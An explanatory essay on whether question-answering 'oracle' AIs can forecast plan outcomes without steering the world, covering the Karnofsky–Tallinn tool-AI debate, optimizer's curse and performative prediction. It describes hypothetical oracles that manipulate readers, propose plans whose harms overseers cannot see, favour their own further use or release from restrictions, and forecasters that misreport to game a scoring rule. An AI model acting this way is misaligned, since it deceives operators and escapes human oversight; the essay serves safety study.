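# Can a question-answering AI report the consequences of plans without steering the world?

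## What would a purely question-answering AI do, and why would anyone want one?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It doesn't place orders or run machinery, so its answers change things only when a person reads them and acts. An operator is anyone who asks the oracle questions or who reads, rates or acts on its answers. An agent is a system that selects its outputs for the outcomes they bring about, such as a program that trades shares to raise the value of a portfolio.

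A system can be both an oracle and an agent, because "oracle" describes what a system outputs and "agent" describes how it chooses that output. A system could do nothing except answer questions and still choose its answers for their effects. Researchers have argued for about twenty years over whether an oracle can avoid this.

At the start of a bad influenza season, a health ministry might have to choose between closing schools for four weeks and spending those weeks on a vaccination drive. Its officials describe both plans to a question-answering AI, or oracle, and ask what would follow from each. The oracle forecasts infections, hospital admissions and lost school days under each plan, with probabilities. The minister reads the forecasts and decides. The oracle provides only the forecasts and plays no part in carrying out the decision.

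### How the proposal entered the debate

A question-answering AI could let people learn the likely consequences of a plan before carrying it out. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) made this case early in a mailing-list message, *Re: Passive AI*. He thought it easier to specify the goal of answering a question within tight limits (such as five seconds, specified circuits and sources, and ten printed pages) than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would wish. People could then ask a very capable system what would happen if they did various things, including building more ambitious AI. Bostrom said he had no settled opinion, and he granted that whoever could ask the questions would hold a great deal of power.

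In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow design raises considerable difficulties. According to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia page on the forum LessWrong, the topics they covered include physical confinement, ways to measure accuracy, and the psychological weak points through which an oracle might manipulate its readers. They concluded that oracles are probably safer than AIs that are free to act.

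Holden Karnofsky, who came from outside the field, proposed a rival version the same year. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend a research group that hoped to give future AI "friendly" goals. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if anyone switched on a powerful AI with such a goal, even after a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the theory behind it. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one allowed no trial run.

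Karnofsky's alternative was a "tool", modelled on Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. In his account, both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then executes the action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, so there is, he wrote, "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation". He distinguished this tool from the oracles he had seen the institute discuss, which he took to be agents locked in a box or agents carefully built to want to be helpful. His tool is still an oracle by the plain definition, because it only outputs answers.

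### The tool as a program

Karnofsky had worked the idea out a year earlier in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. In that exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he sketched the tool in pseudocode, which is code meant for human readers. In words, it runs as follows:

1. Read the operator's request and turn it into a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a number according to how well it meets the request.
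2. Go through a fixed list of all possible actions, one at a time.
3. Run the prediction function on the action and a fixed body of data, which returns the outcome.
4. Run the utility function on that outcome, which returns a score.
5. If the score beats the best so far, store the score and the action.
6. When the list runs out, report the stored action.

Karnofsky pictured the report as an interface that breaks the action into parts and displays predictions for different times and conditions, without executing anything.

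Most of the difficulty lies in the utility function and the prediction function. The ministry's two plans, with invented numbers, illustrate the problem with the utility function. Closing schools averts 30,000 infections but loses 4 million pupil-days, while the vaccination drive averts 24,000 infections and loses no school time. If the utility function counts only infections, the program reports school closure. If it treats 500 lost pupil-days as equal to one infection, the score for closure drops by 8,000 to 22,000, and the program reports vaccination. The forecasts are identical in the two runs, so the recommendation depends on the value assigned to a school day, and the minister may never have formed a view about that. Karnofsky described this component as "just a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants", which understates the difficulty.

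Karnofsky thought the prediction function was the only part that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn replied that this was the part that worried him. The two had by then defined the tool as a fully general AI, better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, and Tallinn wrote that this made the prediction function effectively "a rug" hiding all the potential problems. He thought a system able to forecast the results of any action might have implicit goals, for instance to maximise the probability that its answer is true. He challenged anyone who believed their oracle was safe to explain what guarantees that it could try to answer an extremely hard question, such as whether P equals NP (a famous open problem in computer science), without harmful side effects. Karnofsky didn't think this needed explaining, because the tool would only put the data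 and the action into a formula that produces a prediction, and computers evaluate complicated formulas all the time without interfering in the world.

Karnofsky and Tallinn could not settle this by pointing at the code, because the name "prediction function" specifies what the component returns but not how it is built. It could be a formula that epidemiologists wrote by hand or a network trained for years on rewards. Karnofsky's picture fits the formula well, but whether it fits the network depends on what the training rewarded. Tallinn put the chance that the first general AI would be such a tool, free of side effects and never used to build a different kind of AI, below 10 per cent. He understood Karnofsky's estimate to be above 99 per cent, barring some other catastrophe first, and Karnofsky replied that this might be close enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute published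 a reply to the tool proposal in 2012.

### Describing, ranking and inventing

The six steps also do more than the ministry asked for, since its officials brought their own plans and wanted to know the consequences. Five days before he sent the longer program, Karnofsky had sent Tallinn a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and then prints the prediction. That is enough to report what a plan would do. The program has no utility function and no loop, and it considers only the plans an operator types in.

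To rank the two plans, the system also needs a utility function, which is a standard of better and worse. The operators still wrote the list of plans, and they could even rank them themselves by comparing the two descriptions and arguing about school days.

A system asked to invent a plan also generates the list of options. The program is nearly the same, except that the loop now runs over everything the system can represent as an action. The minister receives the plan selected for its predicted outcome, which may be one that no official had thought of. Michael Wilson, whose objection Bostrom quoted in his 2005 message, already thought this was the dangerous request, because it lets the system optimise reality with the human as its intermediary.

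Karnofsky's longer program comes up with plans itself, as Google Maps does when the user names a destination and the software finds the route. His defence of the longer program, that it merely calculates and prints, fits the two-line program much better. In practice, it is easy to move from asking about a given plan to asking for a new one. In a single meeting, an official could ask what closing schools would do, then which of two plans is better, then whether anything beats both. A LessWrong page similarly distinguishes a "predictor", which turns data into probabilities, a "question-answerer", and an "advisor", which works out what people ought to do. The page concedes that the question-answerer may be hard to tell from the advisor.

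People can lose the safety of an oracle by handing over the decision as well as by handing over the list. Tallinn pointed out that anybody could wrap a predictor in a trivial "master" program that keeps asking it which data to send over the internet to reach some goal, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then sends the data. Karnofsky agreed that such a wrapper was probably easy to write and that a tool this powerful would be enormously dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, but he denied that the danger came from the tool.

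### Influence and steering

Even a plain description has effects. The ministry might read that closing schools would avert 30,000 infections and close them, or the forecast might leak and parents might keep their children at home before the ministry decides. Influence is any effect an answer has on the world, intended or not. An oracle without influence would be useless to the ministry, which asked for the forecast to help it decide.

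Steering is a narrower kind of influence, which arises because a search or a training process selected the answers for their effects. Imagine two oracles that both answer a question about influenza with the figure 30,000. The first computes it from infection records. The developers of the second built many versions over the years and each winter kept the one whose answers had led ministries to the lowest case counts. The second oracle's figure may be just as accurate, but it gives that figure partly because of how similar answers affected ministries in the past. Nobody could tell the two oracles apart from the figure alone. They would have to know whether the answer would have changed if its effects had been different but the facts about influenza had been the same.

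Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make the same distinction between honestly predicting what agents do and what actions lead to, and making predictions in order to influence outcomes. They call a predictor honest if its prior assumptions, the type of model and the data determine its output, with no influence from any preference about the consequences. Such a predictor can still make mistakes, and it can even forecast the effects of its own answers.

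### Rewarding accuracy alone

The obvious way to get forecasts without steering is to reward only accuracy. But a reward that looks fair can encourage exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) starts with one such scheme, in which a forecaster's reward equals the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred.

Suppose the ministry has a swab in a sealed tube and asks a forecaster how likely it is to test positive. The virus is in the tube or it isn't, and nothing she says can change that. She believes the probability is 0.7. If she reports a probability x, the tempting scheme pays her x when the test is positive and 1 − x when it is negative, so she expects

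0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x.

This grows with x, and she does best by claiming to be certain. Now pay her 1 minus the square of her error, that is, 1 − (1 − x)² if the test is positive and 1 − x² if it is negative. Her expected payment becomes

0.79 − (x − 0.7)²,

which is highest when x is exactly 0.7. Every departure from her real belief costs her its square.

| Probability she reports | Expected payment, tempting scheme | Expected payment, squared-error scheme |
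|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 (her belief) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The second scheme, a version of the quadratic rule, is a proper scoring rule. Such a rule pays forecasters the most for reporting their true probabilities, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The other well-known example is the logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) describes both and credits the general idea to work by Brier in 1950. The rules also apply to software. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that a model gets the best expected score only if its probabilities match those of the process that generates the data. So a developer can train a predictor on such a score, and the training will push it toward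 the truth and, apparently, toward nothing else.

The proviso about the outcome matters, though. With her honest report of 0.7, the forecaster collects 0.91 if the swab is positive and 0.51 if it is negative, so she would rather it were positive. This preference is harmless because the tube is sealed.

### The claim

Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe a tool as wanting anything. The current proposal also describes a system without wants, but attributes this to how the system is trained rather than to the kind of program it is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues, proposed a "Scientist AI", a question-answering system that builds theories to explain its data and uses them to compute probabilities, with no preferred state of the world to push toward. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes using this system as a predictor to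 supervise an agent. When the agent proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor "disinterested" because its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers once deployed. Their argument is partly formal and depends on assumptions about how training behaves. They state requirements for the data-preparation step, an important component, but give no finished algorithm for it.

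Yudkowsky, an early critic of the idea, warned in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a powerful optimiser without human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". The opposing claim is that a system that only models outcomes has no reason to prefer any of them. This is not quite true of the forecaster with the sealed tube, but the error makes no difference there. It can matter for the ministry's oracle, because the minister reads its answer before the epidemic and can act on it.

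## Does searching for good plans already amount to optimising the world?

A health ministry that asks an oracle for the best response to an influenza season gets back a plan that beat many others on its predicted outcome. If officials carry the plan out, the season goes much as it would have gone if the oracle had been running the ministry. Several critics of Karnofsky's tool thought this likeness mattered more than the fact that a human gives the order. Their argument does not need the system to want anything, and it has five steps:

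1. The system generates many plans, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and reports the plan with the highest score.
2. The predictions are good enough that plans with higher scores tend to turn out better by that score.
3. People carry out the reported plan more or less as written.
4. The world therefore ends up in a state that the search picked, for its score, out of many possible states. The same thing happens when an agent acts.
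5. The score leaves out some things people care about, and for ambitious goals the highest-scoring plans tend to sacrifice them.

The first step is true of a system that invents plans, but not of one that only describes plans people give it, because that system doesn't score plans or discard any. Ranking falls in between, and how close it comes to inventing depends on the list. Raymond D, a LessWrong commenter, pointed out that he could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, and that only the label on its outputs ("moves" instead of "classifications") would separate it from a chess-playing agent. Chess suits his argument because a program can list every legal move in a position, so ranking the list is already a complete search. The ministry's list has only two plans, both written by officials, so ranking it is much further from inventing plans.

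In his 2012 reply to the tool proposal, Yudkowsky questioned how the search would work. Karnofsky's pseudocode runs through all possible actions, which no real planner can do. Even a route finder uses shortcuts, and on harder problems the answer depends partly on the score and partly on which plans the algorithm can easily generate. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out what a given sequence of turns does, yet computer scientists needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming before a computer could solve every position in at most 20 moves. A planner that outdid humanity on problems like this would have to do original research and write its own code. Karnofsky had assigned all the superhuman ability to the prediction function, but on Yudkowsky's account much of it has to go into the search, the component that makes the first step true.

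The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, gives the fullest defence of the fifth step. Its essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) locates the danger in plans, not in "agents". It considers a plan chosen at random from all those that could be written down and would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technical goal, such as running a copy of a human brain at high speed on a computer. The essay claims that executing this plan would very probably kill everyone, because the capabilities it requires can also do a great deal of other damage. It adds that a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes possible threats, and that humans are both a resource and a possible threat.

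Nobody has sampled from that space, so the claim rests on reasoning about what hard goals require. It also assumes a goal far beyond present human ability. Reducing influenza cases is not such a goal, although eliminating them might be. A planner that varies measures health ministries have already used is also not drawing plans at random. MIRI's essay argues, however, that current machine learning is on track to produce something closer to random draws than to human planning, but this is a forecast that many researchers would dispute.

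### Scoring the plan or scoring its effect on the reader

In the first step, "predicts the outcome of each" can mean predicting what would happen if people carried out the plan, or what would happen if they were shown it. Karnofsky's program does the first. Suppose a plan to confine the whole population for a year would nearly eliminate influenza. Karnofsky's program may rank this plan first, and the minister would read it and reject it. A planner that scored plans by the effects of showing them would rank it low, because the minister would reject it, and the top-ranked plan could be one with a misleading description.

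Yudkowsky borrowed an example of the second kind from a reader. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible, and the system answers that death is near and unavoidable. The patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost, so the answer gets a perfect score if it is judged by its predicted effect.

Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written *Thinking inside the box*, argued that something like the second score arises anyway. In *Tools versus agents* he considers a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could simply start carrying it out. A tool could not usefully propose it, because its operators would become suspicious after two murders and stop, so the plan would fail and score badly. Plans score well if people won't want to stop them, at least until it is too late. This holds even if the planner assumes that the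 minister adopts the plan, because a competent prediction has to allow for officials who give up halfway. The scoring that removes obviously murderous plans therefore also favours plans whose worst effects are hard to see.

Armstrong also argued that plans which send people back to the oracle for more advice will usually have better predicted outcomes, because very capable advice helps with nearly everything. The AI may have no preferences, he wrote, but "its plans will have preferences for using the AI in future". For example, one plan might distribute vaccine on a fixed schedule, while another has people ask the oracle each week where to send the doses. If weekly advice would save lives, the second plan scores higher, and the planner reports it without any tendency to protect its own position. In Armstrong's more alarming versions, the top plans involve building a new AI with particular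 motives or releasing the present one from its restrictions.

The mild version of this is hard to dispute. Whether it does harm depends on the downsides of relying on the system, which a count of infections leaves out. An operator could ask for the best plan that makes no further use of the system, but that plan would lead to more infections.

### Refusing, comparing and amending

Karnofsky's side has most to say about the third step of the argument, that people carry out the plan more or less as written. A minister who receives a plan can reject it, compare it with another or strike out the part about closing nurseries. Each of these breaks the link between the search and the world. Armstrong granted that even an appalling list is worth having, because operators who see it can correct the score and run the search again. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a story in the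 form of an essay, makes a similar concession. In it, somebody asks a text predictor with no goals for a better way to get many paperclips by tomorrow. The predictor replies with a short program that repeatedly queries it for ideas and runs whatever code comes back. The program is a crude agent, which the predictor proposed only because it was a good answer. In the first telling, the user reads the code, sees what it would do and doesn't run it. The disaster happens in a second telling, in which the user runs the code.

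Being able to refuse a plan protects people only as far as they understand it. Armstrong expected real plans to look like "fund that research lab, send this email to this politician", so operators would depend on the system's summary of where such steps lead. If the planner picks summaries by whether people will later agree that they were good, a plan to kill everyone might pass as a cure, provided it also alters the people whose agreement counts. Operators can't find the honest summaries by comparing them, because they don't know what plans the summaries describe. In Yudkowsky's simpler example, the oracle presents a DNA sequence as the recipe for a protein that cures cancer, but nobody can check by eye how the protein will fold.

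Karnofsky answered in the comments that ordinary software faces this problem all the time and copes. Google Maps doesn't reason as he does, but its interface shows him enough to judge a route. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and its individual recommendations were very hard to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of seeing why it recommended what it did. Neither had evidence about systems that plan better than people. For the influenza ministry, the answer depends on the plan. Officials can judge a school closure from experience and test a vaccine before using it widely, but they have little except the forecast by which to judge a forty-step programme that works through the labour market.

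### Is an oracle either ignored or as dangerous as an agent?

Some people draw a much stronger conclusion. In the comments on a post presenting *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one person wrote that if people act in any way on any advice the system gives, then it is an agent. Another wrote that this would mean either nobody acts on an oracle's outputs or the oracle is as much an agent as any other system.

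That second commenter thought the claim clearly false, and the reason suggests a test. An agent's outputs have to change with the listener's response, because they aim at a certain outcome even when people try to prevent it. An oracle's outputs follow a standard such as truth, which stays the same however people respond. Picture a perverse minister who always does the opposite of what an answer seems to favour. An agent bent on keeping cases low would notice this and praise the worse plan. An oracle that only describes plans would give the perverse minister and an obedient one identical forecasts, and the two ministers would produce different epidemics. So acting on a forecast doesn't turn its source into an agent. (The commenter set aside forecasts that alter the outcome they predict.)

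A planner that scores plans on the assumption that people carry them out passes the same test, since it would print the same plan for both ministers. But it differs from an agent only while somebody might decline to carry out the plan. If a minister always obeys, printing the plan has the same effect as executing it. The planner's outputs then bring about exactly the outcomes it selected them for, so its influence counts as steering. Another commenter, with this situation in mind, observed that many people would ask an oracle what code to put in a robot and then simply install it.

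The risk grows when the system is asked repeatedly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* itself warns that anyone can turn a non-agentic system into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal and reporting back what happened after each step. A ministry creates this loop if it asks every Monday for the week's best measure, has civil servants carry it out, and reports the new case numbers the following Monday. The commenter who rejected the strong claim considered this kind of feedback much more dangerous than a single printed plan. With a single plan, both the officials and the planner have to anticipate its failures. A weekly loop lets the system correct for whatever the officials did wrong, whether by mistake or on purpose.

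### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Searching many plans also produces an error, even without any bad motive, and the size of that error shows how strongly the search selects. Suppose the ministry's oracle forecasts the results of 100 plans. Each plan's value is how many more infections it averts than an average plan, in units of 10,000. The true values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each forecast equals the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution, so no single forecast is biased high or low.

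Each forecast is the sum of a true value and an independent error, both with variance 1, so the forecasts have variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the top forecast averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Because true value and error have equal variance, on average half of that 3.5 is true value and half is error. The plan with the top forecast is predicted to avert about 35,000 infections on average, but it averts about 18,000.

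| Plans compared | Average forecast for the top plan | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The right-hand column measures how much the search changes the world if people follow the plan it picks. Ranking the officials' own two plans improves the outcome by 0.4 of a standard deviation, while inventing 10,000 plans and taking the best improves it by 2.7. Ranking therefore does optimise the world, but only a little, and further search brings diminishing returns. The gap between the columns grows at the same pace as the improvement, so the minister who budgets hospital beds from the forecast will run short.

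Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even when the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest forecast then averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its forecast by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the figure is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Real differences between the options shrink the effect, though less than the original paper reported, because its simulation contained a mistake that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*. When the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart, the chooser finds the best option 73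 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 originally printed.

The top-ranked plan can still be a good choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post about similar work of his own, that a decision can be right even when the naive estimate of its value is too high. In the example, a plan worth 1.8 is far better than a plan picked at random, which is worth 0.

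Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each forecast as evidence about the plan's value and combine it with a prior, a distribution describing how good such plans usually are. If true values have variance s² and errors have variance e², the best estimate is the forecast multiplied by s²/(s² + e²). Here that factor is one half, so the oracle reports 1.8 for the winning plan, which is what the plan is worth on average.

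Halving the forecasts works without any adjustment for the number of plans. The halved figure is the average true value of all plans with that forecast, given the information in all the forecasts. The choice of winner depends only on the forecasts, so learning that a plan won adds no information. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for cases where selection depends on both true values and estimates, and stresses that the prior must be well calibrated.

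The bias returns if the oracle's model is wrong. Suppose the oracle assumes that its errors have standard deviation 0.5 when they really have standard deviation 1. It then multiplies its estimates by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and forecasts 2.8 for a plan worth 1.8, which is more than 50% too high. The ranking of plans doesn't change, because every forecast shrinks by the same factor.

The ranking also goes wrong when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar vaccination drive has a forecast of 2 with an error of 0.5, and a novel scheme has a forecast of 3 with an error of 2. Proper shrinkage reduces the forecasts to 1.6 and 0.6, so the familiar plan ranks first. An oracle that treats both forecasts as equally reliable picks the novel scheme. Invented plans are most exposed to this problem because nobody has a record of how well forecasts of them turn out. A reader of *The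 Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* made the same complaint about the Bayesian remedy, that it isn't obvious where the prior should come from.

The ministry can partly check the result without a prior by commissioning a second forecast of the winning plan alone, from people or systems whose errors are independent of the oracle's. Because the plan wasn't selected for doing well on the second forecast, that forecast will average the true 1.8. Running the same oracle again would not help, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

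The arithmetic would be the same if the errors were in the score rather than the forecast. If a count of infections equals what the minister wants plus an independent error, half of the top-scoring plan's apparent merit comes from that error, even if the predictor is flawless.

### Will tools stay tools?

The protection that comes from refusing and amending plans disappears if people stop doing either. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will make them stop, because users want results rather than advice and human checks take time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can't make the system more than twice as fast. As the software improves, the person's share of the delay grows (from 50 to 91 per cent if the software becomes ten times faster), and so does the benefit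 of removing the person. Gwern illustrates the outcome with "advanced chess", in which humans play with computer help. People first chose most of the moves, later picked among the computer's suggestions, and by around 2007 were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern's argument is persuasive for trading, but much less so for a ministry that decides once a winter whether to close schools, where taking an hour to read does almost no harm. Yudkowsky had made the related observation that computers already reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval, though these decisions are frequent, small and reversible. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change elsewhere, but expects the pressure to persist.

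Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be better at thinking. An agent can match any tool by choosing only to talk, and it can do better where actions help, such as by picking which data to learn from or running an experiment. AlphaGo, the Go program, reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. But most of Gwern's examples are choices within a computation or training process, such as which part of an image to examine, and don't require acting on the outside world. Experiments in real schools would reveal more about influenza than old records do, but people could run those experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a predictor's probabilities are enough to design good experiments without training an agent to do it. Eric Drexler, whose 2019 report Gwern lists as further reading, thinks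 narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

Events have so far supported Gwern's economic argument that developers want to build agents and customers will pay for them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reported in 2025 that the leading AI companies were concentrating on systems that plan and act by themselves, and presented its own non-agentic design as an alternative. By 2026 *AI Safety* was proposing to use that design to check an agent's actions, which assumes that agents will be in use. These developments are little evidence that agents make better forecasters, because a company can turn a language model into an agent by adding software that executes its outputs, without improving the model's forecasts.

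Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) uses the competition argument to support oracles. Byrnes reasoned that some more powerful and less safe design will always tempt somebody, so societies will eventually have to agree on a stopping point, and oracles offer a clear one. An auditor could at least hope to verify a rule that the most general AI systems may do nothing except put pixels on a screen, whereas people could argue endlessly about whether an agent's impact is "low enough". Byrnes assumed that an honest oracle already existed, and in 2022 he added a note saying that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. A commenter objected that people can remain in the loop in name while making little practical difference. Byrnes's rule would not prevent that, because an official could approve every plan within seconds of seeing it and still comply.

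## What happens when an accurate answer changes the outcome it predicts?

An oracle that only makes forecasts can still change what it forecasts. Suppose a health ministry publishes an oracle's warning that pharmacies will probably run out of children's fever medicine this winter. Parents who read it buy spare bottles, and the shelves empty sooner. A warning of a severe influenza season can instead make the season milder, because worried people get vaccinated and stay home when they feel ill.

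A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a person who says "I apologize" performs an apology rather than describing one. One of its examples is a navigation service that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road stops being the fastest. A prediction can make its outcome less likely or more likely, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A forecast that a discharged patient will soon return can prompt follow-up care that prevents the return, while a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw the treatment that was keeping the patient alive.

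The reaction function f gives the true probability of an event, f(p), after the oracle announces a probability p. Suppose that announcing an 80 per cent chance of a medicine shortage leaves the chance at 80 per cent, and that each 10-point increase in the announced figure raises the true chance by 2 points. Then announcing 90 per cent makes the true chance 82 per cent, and announcing 50 per cent makes it 74 per cent. Only 80 per cent is still correct once announced, which makes it a fixed point, a prediction for which f(p) = p.

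The medicine forecast violates the assumption behind proper scoring rules that the report doesn't affect the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), and most later work on scoring rules keeps it. The problem is easiest to see with an unconditional question and a published answer, though the ministry could instead ask for a conditional forecast for each plan it might adopt.

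### Can a published forecast come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would alter the activity it described and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that prompts people to make it true. The classic case is a bank run, in which depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

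In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic. Their argument can be drawn in a square, with the announced probability along the bottom, the resulting true probability up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The reaction function starts at the left edge on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0, and ends at the right edge on or below it, because no probability is above 1. If the function is continuous, it must therefore meet the diagonal at some point, called a fixed point, where the forecast comes true after publication. If its slope also stays strictly between -1 and 1, there is only one such point.

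The argument can fail when the reaction to an announcement changes abruptly at some threshold. Suppose the ministry closes schools whenever the announced chance of a severe season is 50 per cent or more, and the true chance is 20 per cent with schools closed and 80 per cent with them open. Any announcement below 50 per cent keeps schools open and makes the true chance 80 per cent, while any announcement of 50 per cent or more closes them and makes it 20 per cent, so no announced number can be accurate. This exception matters in practice because officials who act on thresholds react this way.

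Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in 2020, when Juan Perdomo and colleagues dropped the usual assumption that a model's predictions leave its data unchanged. The 1954 proofs had shown that accurate forecasts exist but gave no efficient way to find them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) provides one. It works even when a small change in the forecast causes a jump in the reaction, provided the predictor may randomise. The forecasts have to pass a chosen set of calibration tests, which compare announced figures with what happened. In the school example, an oracle could announce either just under or just over 50 per cent, each half the time. Severe seasons would then occur in about half of all years, matching the average forecast. But both the forecasts below 50 per cent and those above it would be wrong by about 30 points, so how reassuring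 the result is depends on which tests are chosen.

### A forecast that breaks a bank

The existence of an honest forecast doesn't mean that a scoring rule will reward it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied an expert, human or AI, who knows the reaction function and picks whichever report has the highest expected score. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

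f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. If the newspaper announces a 10 per cent chance of a run, depositors stay calm enough for that forecast to be accurate. If it announces 90 per cent, enough of them panic to make that forecast accurate too.

The paper gives the function and its fixed points, and the scores follow from putting them into the quadratic rule. In the paper's version, this rule pays 1 minus twice the square of the error. When the announcement is p and the true probability is q = f(p), the expected score works out as

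1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)².

The middle term is a deduction for uncertainty, which is largest when the event has a 50% chance of happening and zero when the outcome is certain. The last term is a deduction for misreporting.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance afterwards | Deduction for uncertainty | Deduction for misreporting | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.149 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
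| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0.180 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.480 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0.180 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.102 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

Announcing that a run is certain scores higher than any other report. The announcement is false, since the true chance of a run is then 94.6 per cent, but the falsehood lowers the score by only 0.006, while the more predictable outcome raises it by 0.078 compared with an honest forecast of 90 per cent. The bank very probably collapses, although an honest forecast was available that would have left it with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a run.

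Most of the harm to the bank comes from how the expert chose its report. Among reports that would all turn out roughly true, it picked the one with the most predictable consequences. The inaccuracy matters less, since a forecast that is off by 5 points is good by most standards. Even if a rule could force the expert to be perfectly honest, the expert would be indifferent between reporting 10 and 90 per cent, which both earn 0.82, because the quadratic score doesn't account for the harm a run does.

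This calculation assumes an expert that takes its own influence into account. The table shows only what the scoring rule would reward if training produced such an oracle, not whether training would do so.

### Why honesty almost never scores best

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem in the bank example is general. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction function whose only fixed point is that probability, but under which some other report scores higher. They also show that these cases are typical. For a smooth reaction function drawn at random from any distribution that isn't too concentrated, the probability that a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point is zero.

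The formula for the quadratic score shows why. Start from an honest report and exaggerate slightly. The deduction for misreporting is the square of a small number, so at first it is negligible. Meanwhile, the exaggeration moves the true probability, which changes the deduction for uncertainty in proportion to the move. A small enough lie in the right direction therefore always pays, unless the report has no influence at that point or the honest answer is exactly 50 per cent, where a small move doesn't change the uncertainty. The expert keeps exaggerating until the two effects balance, which happens when

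p − f(p) = (slope of f) × (p − ½).

For the medicine shortage, the slope is 0.2 and the fixed point is 80 per cent. The expert gets the best score by overstating the chance of a shortage as 90 per cent, which raises the true chance from 80 to 82 per cent. That report scores 0.692, while the honest answer of 80 per cent scores 0.68.

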